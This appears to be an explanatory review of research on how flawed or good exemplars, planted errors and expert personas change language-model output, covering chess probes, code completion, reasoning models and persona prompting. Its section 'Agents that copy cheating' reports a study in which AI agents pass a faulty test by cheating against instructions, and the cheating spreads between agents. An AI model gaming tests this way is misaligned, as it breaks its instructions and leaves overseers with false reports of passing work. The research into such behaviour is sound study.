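Suppose a chess model set to a low rating leaves its queen under attack. The low rating may have stopped it from detecting the danger. Or the model may have detected the danger and predicted the careless move anyway, because weak players make that move. The weights are the same at every rating, so the model always contains the knowledge needed to detect the danger, but it may not apply that knowledge to the current board when the rating is low. If it does apply it, a better prompt only has to change how the model uses what it has already computed.

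Jiao, Eilender and colleagues tested this in *Playing Dumb* (2026) on Maia-2, a model that predicts a human's move from a board and a rating category. They listed 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once. They trained probes to detect each concept in Maia-2's activity at each of its 11 rating categories. Average accuracy was about 96% at every rating, and probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. But move quality changed sharply with the rating.

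Next, they retrained only the output layer, which converts the model's final internal state into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of its weights. In a separate experiment, they left the weights unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. The table gives the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move.

| Rating band | Original model | Features amplified | Output layer retrained |
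|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features raised the result in the lowest band to only 16.3%. The retrained layer could also have memorised answers for the low-rated states, so Jiao and colleagues trained another version using only states from the highest rating. It still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. The internal states of the "weak" player therefore contained most of the information needed to find the strong move.

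These results depend heavily on the choice of positions. Jiao and colleagues kept only positions where Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating and found the best move at some higher one. The 14.4% is therefore low by design, and Maia-2 could already solve every position in the set. The experiment did not include positions that Maia-2 could not solve at any rating.

The concepts are also facts about the current board, which Maia-2 receives in full at every rating. Planning several moves ahead might suffer more at low ratings. Finally, Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, and from the second band up these layers did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts. Each layer had in effect learned which kind of threat or opportunity to act on. The results are still evidence that Maia-2 retained the relevant facts at low ratings, but it needed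 the separately trained layers to turn them into good moves.

### From chess to code and prose

Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work this way, and Karvonen points out that chess lacks the ambiguity of natural language. Chess skill also fits reasonably well on one scale, but writing skill fits less well because a writer can argue precisely in clumsy sentences. The chess results show that next-token training can produce a skill estimate that affects the output. Whether it does so for prose or code has to be tested in models trained on them.

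For code, the findings are mixed. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, used the internal activity of four language models to pick the correct program out of four candidates, where guessing would score 25%. On one benchmark, their best method scored 71% to 77% when they fitted it to other tasks from the same benchmark. When they fitted it to a different benchmark, it scored 36% to 41% in three of the models, and when they fitted it to simple machine-written tasks, it did about as well as guessing. Fitting it to pairs of programs that differed only in a bug didn't help either. A general sense of good code should carry over better than this, so the method was probably picking up features specific to the benchmark it was fitted to.

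*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe could predict whether a model's code would pass before the model had written any of it. The probe ranked a success above a failure about 84% of the time, compared with 66% for a prediction based on prompt length. But this could reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than the skill of an author.

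Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, tried an intervention like Karvonen's on six diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. Probes could separate working code from failing code in all six. Adding the "correct" direction to the models' activity did not reliably improve the code, while adding the opposite direction made it worse. Karvonen's chess models responded in much the same way when games began from the normal starting position. Their large gain came after a misleading opening, so a closer parallel would add the direction after a prompt full of bad code.

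For prose, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, trained probes to predict human markers' scores for student essays, and tested them on essay topics not used in training. In Llama 2, agreement with the markers averaged 0.652 (1 is perfect) when the input included an instruction to evaluate the essay, and 0.527 when it contained only the essay. The lower figure is more relevant to exemplars, since people who paste in a sample of good writing don't usually ask the model to mark it. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because Chi and colleagues used the test essays to pick the best-performing part of the network.

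A probe on prose may also be detecting something simpler than quality. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) defines its "quality signal" as the difference between human-written text and machine back-translated text, so its probe could succeed by detecting traces of translation. *Represented but misread* (2026), which looks for information about authorship inside language models, guards against this by comparing its probes with classifiers that use only surface features, such as word sequences, sentence length and punctuation. Probes for essay scores need the same check, since longer essays with fewer spelling mistakes tend to get better marks.

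None of these studies of prose repeats Karvonen's most informative test. To repeat it, researchers would give a language model a badly written opening, add a vector for skilled writing, and ask readers whether the continuation improved.

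## Do flawed examples make the output worse?

Researchers can test whether a model matches the quality of its prompt by varying the quality of the examples and running the programs it then writes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* did this with Codex, placing either correct or subtly buggy solutions before each problem. Researchers have since planted mistakes in half-finished programs, in long sums, and in conversations where the model seems to have answered wrongly before. Most of these mistakes made the output worse, but only some of that decline has much to do with skill.

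### Codex after correct and buggy examples

The bugs were easy to miss. One function should have listed the planets between any two given planets, but it returned nothing when the outer planet was given first. Another should have sorted the letters in each word of a sentence, but it split the sentence at underscores instead of spaces.

Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap widened with model size (the largest Codex had 12 billion parameters). In some prompts, the researchers used a comment just before the new problem to tell the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. This helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also wrote better code with correct examples than with none. Part of that improvement could come from seeing the layout of a solution, but this would not explain the gap between the results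 with correct and buggy examples.

The researchers concluded that Codex was capable of better code than it produced. They counted a model as capable of a task if a change of prompt or a little further training could get it to do the task, since these methods bring out ability more than they add it. Codex wrote better code when given correct examples, with no change to its weights, so it already had the ability. The researchers also assumed that light fine-tuning could teach Codex to recognise a request for correct code. They therefore called the result misalignment, meaning that the model fails to do what the user wants although it could, rather than incompetence. Their conclusion about ability does not depend on the fine-tuning assumption, but the misalignment label does.

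The trend with size is another reason to doubt that the buggy code merely confused Codex as unusual input. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code after buggy prompts than smaller ones did, although their performance dropped further from what they achieved after clean prompts. Confusion alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

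### Why a larger model loses more

The mixture formula can produce both trends. With only two kinds of author, the expected success rate is

success = w·s_E + (1 − w)·s_O

where w is the probability that an expert is writing, and s_E and s_O are the model's success rates when it continues as an expert and as an ordinary author. If correct examples raise w to w₊ and buggy ones lower it to w₋, the gap between the two prompts is

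gap = (w₊ − w₋)(s_E − s_O)

A larger model may be better at detecting bugs, which increases the first factor, and may have more ability that it can hold back, which increases the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model succeeds 30% of the time as an expert and 20% as an ordinary author, and that the examples move w only between 0.4 and 0.6. It scores 24% after buggy examples and 26% after correct ones. A larger model with rates of 80% and 50%, whose w moves between 0.2 and 0.8, scores 56% and 74%. The larger model does better after either prompt, but the gap between its two scores is 18 points, compared with 2 for the small model.

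Larger models may also be better at picking up any pattern in a prompt. In one task described by McKenzie and colleagues, the prompt contained ten correctly answered questions about whether a person had been right to take a bet. In these examples, every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost. The final question concerned someone who took a terrible bet and won. Small models answered roughly at random, while many larger ones did worse than chance, apparently because they had learned from the examples to judge bets by their results. No example contained a mistake, so the decline can't be explained by models inferring an incompetent author. GPT-4 did well on the task, which is also a reason not to assume that the Codex trend extends to today's much larger models.

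### A bug in the code to be completed

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the mistake inside the program the model had to finish. In one dataset, they reversed one operator, such as a plus sign, in a correct solution, checked that the result failed its tests, and cut the program off after the changed line. In another, they used the first halves of rejected programs that people had submitted to coding contests. The table gives the range of success rates across four models of up to 6 billion parameters.

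| Start of the program | Reversed operator | Real contest mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.1–54.9% | 24.1–37.8% |
| None supplied | 3.9–9.3% | 2.9–8.6% |
| Buggy | 0.5–3.1% | 1.2–4.3% |

These drops are very large, but the buggy code made the task harder as well as making the context worse. A correct start gives the model part of the answer, while a buggy one stays in the finished program. The model then has to write an ending that compensates for the bug, and sometimes no reasonable ending exists.

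Dinh and colleagues inspected their best model's failures and found that in 90% of them it had written much the same ending as it would have after correct code. If the model had treated the bug as a sign of a careless programmer, the ending should have changed. Instead, the model usually failed because it didn't respond to the bug. When a second program rewrote suspicious lines before the model continued the code, the model's success rate on code with reversed operators rose from 3.1% to 24.9%, but its success rate on correct code fell from 54.9% to 49.6%.

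Models can also produce buggy code from memory. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025), seven models received the opening of a real Java file, cut off just before a line that had once contained a bug, and had to write that line. Their versions were about as likely to resemble the old bug as the fix. GPT-4 wrote an exact copy of the correct line 12% of the time, compared with 30% for similar lines with no history of bugs. GPT-4o's buggy lines matched the historical bug character for character 83% of the time, compared with 15% for Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model. Guo and colleagues report an average of 44%, but the counts in their results give about 40%.

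The prompts in that experiment stopped before the faulty line, so they contained no bug for the models to imitate. The models had probably been trained on the files before someone fixed them. Using well-known work as an example therefore carries a separate risk, because the model may reproduce the rest of the original from its training, including its faults.

### Errors in a model's own record

A model's own earlier mistakes can also serve as flawed examples. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task whose individual steps even small models can do. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share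 were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

The model became worse at simple addition as the share of planted errors rose. An answer counted as correct if the model had properly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried over from a wrong total do not explain the drop in accuracy.

Increasing the size of the model did not help with this. It did help with the separate problem of long prompts, since models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors. But they too became less accurate as the errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were producing a likely continuation of an error-prone record, which fits the skill explanation well. But the record could also have changed the apparent task, because a long list of incorrect sums is evidence that the rule is something other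 than exact addition.

A single mistake seems to have a different effect. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to number a long series of records, and at one point added 10 to the number in the model's previous answer. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number but still added one each time, so the error shifted its count without making it worse at counting. When each later message included the last correct number, the model returned to the right count within one or two steps.

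### Does reasoning first protect a model?

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers, may have weakened the tendency to continue the text in the likeliest way. The models also worked out each new sum without referring back to their earlier answers. Models that didn't reason recovered when the researchers removed the earlier turns from the prompt, which gives the second reason some support. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

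Reasoning protects a model less when the mistake is in an attempt at the same problem it has to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect attempts at a problem and told them to check each attempt before writing a new solution. The researchers used problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. On competition mathematics, most of the open models lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, with large differences between models. The table shows the scores on one set of ten problems, with 16 attempts at each.

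| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

Cheng and colleagues then told the models that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy it. Scores still fell substantially on most of the tests. Some models, including GPT-OSS-20B, did badly even when they had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, whereas the Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft.

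In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, and a solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another and found that solutions written after a wrong draft were closer in structure to that draft than solutions written without it. The models had rejected the draft's answer but kept some of its approach, which is better evidence of copying than of a lower estimate of the author's skill.

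Exemplars usually solve a different problem from the user's, so they resemble Sinha and colleagues' earlier sums more than Cheng and colleagues' drafts. A flawed exemplar may therefore do a reasoning model little harm, as long as the model does not need to consult it. That is a major condition, because people generally include an exemplar so that the model will use it.

### Repeating a suggested mistake

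Strong models can also perform much worse when a conversation contains a wrong answer. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have overtaken. The wrong answer appeared either as the user's suggestion or as the model's reply in earlier turns, and nobody corrected it. Performance fell by about 40% in coding and 38% in mathematics, averaged over the two cases.

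For the coding result, Nam and colleagues tested each model on 50 problems that it had failed on its first try, and they planted the model's most common mistake. The models were already prone to fail these problems, so the loss on typical ones could be smaller. The mathematics result, which comes from 43 questions about shapes, does not have this weakness. If a model always answered a question correctly, the planted mistake was a random number between 0 and 100. In further tests on smaller open models, accuracy without the planted mistake was a poor predictor of accuracy with it, which suggests that competence alone gives little protection against planted mistakes.

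Nam and colleagues also checked which wrong answers the models gave. Seven open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters answered difficult four-option science questions after one randomly chosen wrong option had appeared in earlier turns. If this planted answer had only made the models more error-prone in general, about a third of their errors would have matched it. After two repetitions, between 45% and 87% did, depending on the model, and after ten, between 75% and 99%. By then the models were mostly repeating the planted mistake, so the result gives little support to the idea that a bad example lowers skill in general.

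### When the example is correct but limits variety

A correct example can also have a drawback. Nam and colleagues wrote working but unusual solutions to five programming problems. One problem involved rearranging the letters "abc", and their solution listed all six arrangements with the right answer for each. They showed a solution to the model and counted how many different programs it wrote in 50 attempts. The table gives the average over the five problems.

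| Model | No example | User suggests the solution | Solution in five earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.6 | 20.4 | 27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 50.0 | 40.8 |

On three of the five problems, Claude wrote the same program 50 times after seeing the solution in its earlier replies. A user's suggestion did not change the number of different programs Gemini wrote, but two programs counted as different if a single character differed, so many of them could have been nearly the same. Five problems is also a very small sample.

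The pattern was similar for open-ended questions, which were tested with many more prompts. On one set of real users' questions, Gemini gave an average of 49.4 different answers in 50 attempts, but only 7.9 after five earlier turns containing the same reply. GPT-4.1's average fell only from 48.5 to 45.6. Five identical replies influence a model much more strongly than a single exemplar does, and post-trained models already tend toward similar answers without any exemplar. Still, someone who wants several different drafts has reason to show the model several different exemplars, or none.

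### Training on planted errors

If bad context does harm because models learn to continue whatever they are given, different training should help. Nam and colleagues trained three open models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with wrong answers planted in the prompt, and rewarded them for answering correctly anyway. They then tested these models on prompts with planted mistakes, comparing them with models that had the same training without planted errors. Accuracy was on average 43% higher for the models trained with planted errors when the mistakes appeared in earlier replies, and 60% higher when they came from the user.

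Results varied a lot around the averages. Planted errors barely helped the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on logical and scientific questions but helped it a lot on questions about people's beliefs and motives. When the mistakes were in earlier replies, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma's score on the difficult science questions rose from 4% to 34%. A model that ruled out the planted answer and guessed among the other three would score 33%, so some of the gain may come from learning to avoid the suggested option, which would be a bad habit in a model whose users also show it correct work.

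The training also did not reliably help the models correct their own mistakes over several attempts. Nam and colleagues explain that the training preserves the ability a model has without the bad context but doesn't add to it.

### Agents that copy cheating

Models also pick up behavior from examples. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Among agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone. The rate was 94% when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, and 4% when the record showed only honest work.

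The cheating agents wrote competent code. They produced their own versions of the cheat, and these worked. Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted label may serve as permission, or the teammate's code may show agents how to pass a test that honest code always fails. Both seem to play a part. The label mattered, because adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. But most agents still cheated, and in another experiment, where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one also cheated. As with the comment in the Codex prompts and the warnings about wrong drafts, labelling the example as bad removed only part of its influence.

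Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, none of it labelled as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% when the honest agents posted none.

Cheating carried over to new problems in some conditions. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a second problem with an empty record if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first, compared with 32% if their first record had been empty. In the large networks, though, no agent cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This shows that a capable model can read a bad example without following it,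 perhaps because of differences in alignment training.

### From harm to benefit

When flawed examples make a model's output worse, this can show that the model can produce better work and that examples affect whether it does. It doesn't show how much good examples would improve the output. That depends on how the model behaves with no examples, and a post-trained model may have very little room to improve.

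In the running sums, for example, errors in the record lowered accuracy, but an error-free record did not raise it above its first-turn level, which was already almost perfect for most models. Correct drafts generally helped the reasoning models in Cheng and colleagues' study, but a correct draft contains the answer to the problem, which an ordinary example does not.

Bad examples can also do harm in ways that good examples can't help. The model may repeat a wrong answer suggested for the same question, and it has to work around a bug in a half-finished program. Results from these two setups are therefore weak evidence about examples of good work, even though the effects are among the largest. The Codex experiment provides much better evidence, because its examples solved other problems and some prompts had no examples. It supports a benefit from correct examples in a model trained mainly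 to continue code, although we can't tell from the pass rates alone whether the model inferred skill from the examples or copied their habits.

Recent reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did only slightly worse when they saw wrong drafts, but this doesn't show that good examples have stopped helping them. Examples of any quality may now have less influence on these models, or the models may be better at telling which examples to use. In the second case, good examples might still help even though bad ones do little harm.

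## Is a phrase such as "written by an expert" enough?

Adding "written by an expert" to a prompt is easier than finding or writing a good exemplar. If the phrase improved the output nearly as much, exemplars would seldom be worth the effort. It is reasonable to expect the phrase to help with base models, but most tests have used post-trained models, where it changes the style of an answer more reliably than its accuracy.

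### The masterful translator

Reynolds and McDonell argued that a prompt for GPT-3 should rule out the continuations a user doesn't want. Their masterful-translator prompt, shown earlier, rules out the extra French that often followed the bare request. It also makes a clumsy translation unlikely, because a narrator who has just announced a flawless translation will not normally give a bad one. This suits a base model, which was trained on the work of translators of every level and has nothing else to steer it toward a good translation.

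Their results, scored by overlap with a human translation, give little support to the word "masterful" itself.

| Prompt, with no examples | Smaller GPT-3 | Larger GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original prompt, rerun | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Plain "French: … English:" layout | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Masterful translator | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Most of the improvement came from a clearer layout. The sentence about a masterful translator added three points in the smaller model and nothing in the larger one. Isolating the effect of the claim of skill would have required testing the same sentence without "masterful" and "flawlessly".

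A claim of expertise also leaves the choice of expert to the model. Another of their prompts was a story about a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question. The question was how to make sure that advanced AI is aligned, and the model completed the story with Elon Musk as the expert.

### Expert roles on questions with right answers

With post-trained models, people usually phrase the claim as a role, or persona, such as "You are an expert in law". Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested roles on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They prompted Vicuna-13B, an open model, to answer as if it were a given expert. It scored highest as an expert in the question's subject, lower as an expert in a neighbouring subject, and lowest as an expert in an unrelated field.

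The gap was larger when ChatGPT described bird species and car models and an image classifier used the descriptions to identify photographs. Descriptions written in the role of the matching expert (an ornithologist for birds, a mechanic for cars) worked about twice as well as those in the other expert's role.

These comparisons don't show whether the right expert role is better than no role. The mechanic role may simply make ChatGPT's description of a cuckoo worse than it would be without a role. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) lists this study among several that lacked a control with no persona.

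Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared prompts that assigned the model a role with prompts that didn't. They tested 162 roles, including occupations and family relationships, on nine open models and 2,410 MMLU questions. None of the roles did significantly better than a prompt without one. Most made no detectable difference, and some lowered the score. Roles that matched the subject of the question scored only about 0.4 percentage points higher than roles that didn't.

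Choosing the best role separately for each question would have raised scores considerably, but this would have required already knowing the answers. Among 162 attempts at a four-option question, some will be right by luck. When Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best role in advance, most of their methods barely beat picking one at random.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models a different set of 162 personas. Averaged over the models, MMLU scores rose with the persona's level of education, from high school to college to graduate school. But the models ranked highest on the test as a whole when they had no persona, so even the graduate-educated persona brought no improvement.

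Expert personas did better in their own specialties. The psychologist persona came first on psychology questions, where the prompt without a persona came third. In law and computer science, the best matching expert outranked the prompt without a persona, but the average matching expert did not. On health questions, the prompt without a persona came first, and the eleven medical personas had an average rank of about 59. Picking one plausible expert is therefore unlikely to help much.

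More specific phrases have done somewhat better. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks and found no significant average gain from a general phrase such as "You are an expert in math". They also had a separate model write a phrase to suit each question. One sample they gave that model, for a problem about the diameter of a pizza, was "You are an expert in computing the area of a circle". The narrower of these tailored phrases brought significant gains. But the pizza phrase also contains a hint about how to solve the problem, and the hint might help just as much without the word "expert".

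In the same experiments, adding irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered scores on average. A small drop after adding an expert phrase is therefore weak evidence about how the model interprets expertise, since an irrelevant detail can cause a similar drop.

### Better manner, lower accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas on six models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Eight personas were experts in particular kinds of task, and four described a general attitude, such as a critic's. Each persona came in three lengths, from a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician.") to a description of about 150.

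Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. On open-ended tasks, which another model graded from 1 to 10, the long personas raised scores in writing, roleplay, reasoning, science, and extracting information from a text, but lowered them in mathematics, coding, and the humanities.

Hu and colleagues explain this by when in training a model acquires each ability. Models learn facts in pretraining, and tone, format and when to refuse in post-training. A persona resembles the instructions used in post-training, so it strengthens the behaviors learned there. On their account, it also puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, and a longer persona interferes more.

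In one of their examples, a model with a writer persona added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list to its request for feedback on a financial report, and the request's grade rose from 7 to 9. But in another, Mistral-7B with a mathematician persona miscounted the outcomes of two dice in a problem that it had solved correctly without the persona.

The account is plausible for tone and refusals. With a "safety monitor" persona, a model refused 70.9% of manipulative harmful requests, up from 53.2%. The account fits reasoning less well. Hu and colleagues count reasoning without examples as an ability from pretraining, so personas should damage it, but they attribute the higher reasoning scores to better formatting.

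The size of the effects is also uncertain. The MMLU figures appear to come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the other models' results differed widely. With matching personas, Mistral-7B's score fell by 1.4 points, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 68.4% to 46.3%. On social science questions, where the persona described a helpful assistant, Llama scored 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Lost knowledge alone would not normally push a score below chance. The researchers scored each answer by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, so the persona may have disrupted the model's choice of letter while leaving much of its knowledge intact.

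The gains in judged quality are no more certain. Each category had only ten questions, and the margins of error were often around half a point, as large as most of the gains. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 7.56 across all eight categories without a persona and 7.53 with the matching expert persona. Mistral-7B scored lower with the expert persona than without one in every category.

Models used as judges also tend to favour long answers. When Hu and colleagues had Mistral-7B grade its own answers, it chose the mathematician's version in 68 of 100 comparisons. When a larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded the main tests, the same persona lowered Mistral's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. The larger judge could evidently detect wrong sums, but an email or a story has no correct answer to check, so its scores there may also partly reflect length and formatting.

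Because the effect varied by task, Hu and colleagues built PRISM, a training method that keeps a persona's influence only where it helps. The model writes questions, answers each with and without a persona, and picks the better answer. The researchers then train a small add-on to reproduce the persona answers that were picked, without the persona in the prompt, and a switch that keeps the add-on off for other questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM raised a combined score for quality, knowledge and safety from 71.8 to 73.5 and left MMLU accuracy unchanged. Prompting with the matching expert persona raised the combined score to 72.2.

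*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division with a much larger set of open-ended questions. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, three of which appear here.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
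| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role chosen for the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost identical, but the answers differed. Expert roles made the answers seem deeper and harder to read, but accuracy stayed about the same. The detailed roles also made them longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. That helped slightly when someone wanted advice, such as about chest pain, and hurt when someone wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation. The judge may have mistaken jargon for depth, since Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology.

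### Weak evidence, or only a change of style?

One explanation for these results is that the phrase is real but weak evidence of skill. If so, adding "expert" to a prompt should still raise accuracy a little wherever the model has ability it isn't already using.

Alternatively, post-training may have already made the model favour the best answer it can give. If so, the word "expert" can't bring out any unused ability and only makes the model sound more like an expert. This explanation better fits Xiao and colleagues' results, in which accuracy stayed flat but style changed. It also fits the results for the two reasoning models Hu and colleagues tested, which did better on reasoning, coding and science tasks with almost any persona, including ones from unrelated fields. Expertise can't explain that gain, but a longer prompt might.

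Claims of low skill provide a further test of the two explanations. In the earlier invented example, the success rate could range only from 30% to 80%. The base model started at 32.5%, so a claim of high skill could raise its rate by up to 47.5 points, while a claim of low skill could lower it by at most 2.5. The post-trained model started at 75%, so a claim of high skill could raise its rate by at most 5 points, while a claim of low skill could lower it by up to 45. If claims of low skill lower a model's performance much more than claims of high skill raise it, the model was probably near its best to begin with.

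Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, ran this comparison on 100 school mathematics problems, describing the model as a pupil who either excels at mathematics or struggles with it.

| Model | No persona | Strong pupil | Weak pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% |
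| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

In most of these models, the weak-pupil prompt lowered scores far more than the strong-pupil prompt raised them. Several models had almost no room to improve, but the small Llama model and GPT-3.5 did, and they gained only two or three points.

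However, the description of the weak pupil ended with an instruction to make realistic mistakes, so the models may have been following that rather than inferring lower skill. In a preliminary trial, Senthil Kumar and colleagues used a single sentence that called the student above or below average at mathematics, and the outputs were identical. That sentence should have had some effect if the models had treated it as evidence about the author. The reasoning model o1 got almost everything right in both roles, but its reasoning read very differently when it played the weak pupil.

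Other tests of low-skill roles have had mixed results. When Salewski and colleagues had Vicuna-13B choose repeatedly between two gambles, its winnings rose with the age of its assigned persona, up to 20, and then levelled off. Such roles hardly affected stronger models. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-4o scored 95.2% on medical licensing questions with no persona, 96.0% as a weak student and 95.5% as a strong one.

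The same holds for some models from 2026. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave models Norwegian reading tests and told them to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11, who "may not always answer correctly". Real pupils averaged 68.7%. In the role, GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5%. Claiming low ability barely affects accuracy here either, so the asymmetry has almost disappeared. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model adjusts its competence to whatever the prompt says about the author, although the questions were easy and the models could see the relevant text. Balog and Bakken came closer to the pupils' real scores by restricting how many statements from the text the model could use to answer.

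## Do worked examples still help on problems with a right answer?

Worked examples used to make models' answers more accurate, often by a wide margin, whereas telling a model it is an expert rarely has. Recent models do about as well on ordinary mathematics problems without examples, and some do better. Developers still commonly include a few examples in the prompt when they report a new model's scores.

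### What examples did for early models

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model reads a passage and supplies its missing last word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The examples presented the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, which showed that the answer had to be a single word ending the sentence. One example was apparently too few to establish the pattern. Much of the ten-point gain may have come from this format rather than from a better understanding of the passages.

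Examples improved arithmetic more when they included the steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter base model from Google, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They put eight solved problems before each question. PaLM got 17.9% right when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they also showed the steps.

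Writing out the steps lets a model reach a difficult answer through a series of easier predictions. When researchers put the steps after the answer in the examples, the benefit disappeared, even though the examples contained the same information. The examples evidently helped by getting the model to work through the steps before answering.

A short instruction can have much the same effect. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt of a later GPT-3 model. With no examples, the phrase raised the model's GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples raised it to 48.7%, so the phrase alone produced about four-fifths of the gain that the examples did.

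A simple formula shows why this gain would shrink as models improve. Let s be the probability that a model writes out its steps without any examples, h its success rate when it does, and l its success rate when it doesn't. Suppose that examples make it write steps every time, but cost it d percentage points because it also has to adapt to their style. Then

gain = (1 − s)(h − l) − d

If h is 80%, l is 20% and d is 5 points (all invented values), a model that writes out its steps 10% of the time gains 49 points from the examples, while one that already does so 98% of the time loses about 4 points.

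### Do the answers in the examples matter?

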